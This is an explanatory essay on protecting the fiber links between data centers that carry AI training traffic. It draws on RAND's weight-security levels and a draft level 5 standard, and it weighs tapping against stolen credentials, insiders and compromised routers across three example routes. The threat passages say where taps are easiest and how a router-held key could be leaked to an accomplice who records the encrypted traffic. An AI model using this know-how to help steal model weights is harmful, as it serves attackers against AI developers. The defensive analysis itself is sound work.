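RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The measures most relevant to traffic between sites are these:

| Level | Attackers | Measures relevant to links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights with at least 128 bits on untrusted networks |
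| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Never send readable weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Have several people approve each full copy |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Limit output in hardware, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely and let out at most 50 GB a month |

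MACsec or encryption of the transport frame meets the link requirements of levels 1 and 2. Encryption is not enough at level 4, where RAND also limits output over every network connection between the protected equipment and the outside world. The protected equipment can be a single device or a whole data center. For a 2 TB model, the 5% limit is 100 GB, which one 400 Gb/s wavelength carries in two seconds. An operator could avoid the limit only by treating both data centers and the fiber between them as one protected area, which would require guarding the fiber.

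Some of RAND's experts considered these limits very useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously interfere with legitimate work. The limits are meant to stop an intruder who already controls a machine at the site from sending the weights out. Link encryption doesn't prevent this, because it encrypts and forwards the intruder's data like any other traffic. A multi-site link gives the intruder a very high-bandwidth path out of the building, but the data reaches only the other site unless the intruder also controls something along the route.

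Thiergart and colleagues have written a draft standard for level 5, dated March 2026, and hope AI companies can meet it by 2028 or 2029. People who work on security at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft allows an isolated network to span several facilities if every connection between them has at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. A flaw in one supplier's product would then leave the other layer intact. But if both products agreed on keys with the same elliptic curve, a mathematical attack on that curve could break both. An operator that wants two independent layers therefore needs different key exchange methods as well as different suppliers.

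The draft is much stricter about the weights. Any system with direct access to them, including one that trains the model, must be in a "weight enclave" inside a single facility. Enclaves at different facilities can't have a direct network connection. Data that exceeds an enclave's output limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make geographically distributed training infeasible. They suggest a speculative alternative: reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day on physical media. At five seconds per step, a day is about 17,000 steps. Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes each part of a model about every hundred steps, so its results provide little evidence about whether a daily exchange would work.

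The draft leaves open whether even several certified encryptors in series can secure a long-distance connection against a national government. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence and say it may change their requirements. For now, they also require protected cabling for enclave traffic that leaves a guarded zone, even if it is encrypted. The usual rules for classified facilities require such cabling only for unencrypted traffic. Protected cabling is practical between neighboring buildings but not across several states.

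A more recent RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes level 5 facilities for serving trained models, with strict internal partitions and one-way data connections. RAND says companies can build them with existing technology. The design limits connectivity and keeps software fixed, which would be hard to reconcile with a training run that exchanges updates with another site all day.

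### Other ways to steal a model

For an attacker who wants the weights, stolen credentials have advantages over tapping. Someone who logs in as an employee with the right access can work from another country and gets complete, labeled files that are already decrypted. RAND describes a breach of the password manager LastPass that began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

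Logins leave records, however, and a company can limit what each account may do. At level 3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. The best reason for a capable attacker to consider a fiber tap is that it avoids these controls, since it needs no account and leaves nothing in the access logs.

RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An insider can also supply information that is mostly absent from training traffic. In a later report, RAND points out that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them much harder to contain than weights. An eavesdropper who captured a model's weights would still know little about how the company had trained it.

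A compromised border router is closer to a tap. If the router does the encrypting, an intruder who controls it can read the traffic without going near the fiber. Getting the data out of the building is harder, so the intruder might send out only the encryption key, which is small enough to fit under any output limit that RAND suggests, while an accomplice taps the fiber and records the encrypted traffic. A tap can therefore make a small breach inside the building much more damaging.

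| Method | Does link encryption stop it? | What a second site adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber tap | Yes, if the keys stay secret and the encryption is sound | The exposed link itself |
| Stolen credentials | No | Possibly more accounts and login systems |
| Insider | No | More staff and contractors |
| Compromised router | Not if the router holds the keys | More routers with readable data |

Multi-site training adds only a little to the threat from tapping if the links are well encrypted, since an attacker will usually do better with stolen credentials or an insider. It adds a lot if an unencrypted link carries model weights, because a state could then take the model without breaking into either data center. The public record gives no reason to rank tapping first among the ways to steal a model. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked,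 and neither is known to have involved a fiber tap.

### A private campus fiber

Suppose two buildings stand 1 km apart on fenced land, and the operator owns the fiber and duct between them. An outsider would have to get past the fence and into the duct to tap the fiber. A maintenance contractor would find this much easier.

This short link would be the easiest of the three to record once someone reached the fiber, because a simple receiver is often enough. Its traffic could also be especially revealing, since sending full sets of weights is more practical over a short distance.

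An operator might leave a 1 km link between data centers on one campus unencrypted because it considers the whole campus to be inside its security boundary. MACsec would add about 0.3 microseconds to the 5 microseconds that light takes to travel that distance. That is a larger share than on a long route, but still a small delay for a training run. The operator could also put the fiber in sealed, alarmed conduit and inspect all of it regularly, which isn't possible on a 100 km route. A tap is unlikely on such a link, but encryption adds so little delay that the operator has little reason to accept even that risk.

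### A leased 100 km route

In the second case, the operator leases unused fiber from a carrier and installs its own equipment at both ends. The route is short enough to need no amplifier huts, but it may still pass through the carrier's buildings, where technicians can connect and disconnect fibers at patch panels.

If the carrier installed a splitter, the operator would see a short outage and then a slightly weaker signal, the same signs as a routine repair. If the traffic were unencrypted, all four premises would hold for an attacker with the carrier's help, and the operator might never discover the tap.

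Encryption greatly reduces the threat from tapping, provided the operator controls it and the carrier has no access to the keys. The two ends of the link are only 100 km apart, so an employee could deliver pre-shared keys by car.

If the operator instead leased capacity on the carrier's transponders, it would need to encrypt the traffic before handing it over, using settings compatible with the carrier's network.

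### An 1,100 km route with a regenerator

A route as long as the one between Atlanta and Wisconsin would have between 11 and 18 amplifier huts. Suppose that it also has one regenerator, and that each of these sites has a 1% chance per year of an intruder installing a tap that nobody notices. The 1% is only an assumption. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one tap in a year is

1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 11%

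with 11 huts and the regenerator, and about 17% with 18 huts. The cable between the huts adds further opportunities.

On an unencrypted link, the regenerator would be the easiest of these places to copy the data, because an intruder there wouldn't need coherent receivers. If the data centers encrypt the traffic and the regenerator doesn't decrypt it, an intruder at any of these places gets only encrypted data. The number of huts then affects the risk of sabotage but has little effect on secrecy. A regenerator that decrypts is a serious weakness. The operator can replace it with one that passes encrypted frames through, or remove it and run long-range 800 Gb/s modules such as Marvell's at 400 Gb/s. Running the modules at the lower rate would require twice as many wavelengths for the same traffic.

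Distance also gives the operator a reason to choose training methods that don't send weights. Servers can encrypt checkpoints before sending them to the router, which gives the most valuable files a second layer of encryption without new optical equipment.

These measures would stop an eavesdropper with access only to the fiber. They might not stop the attacker Thiergart and colleagues consider, who could spend years looking for a flaw in an encryptor or recruiting someone with access to the keys. Under their draft, the operator couldn't connect two weight enclaves over this route, however many encryptors it installed.
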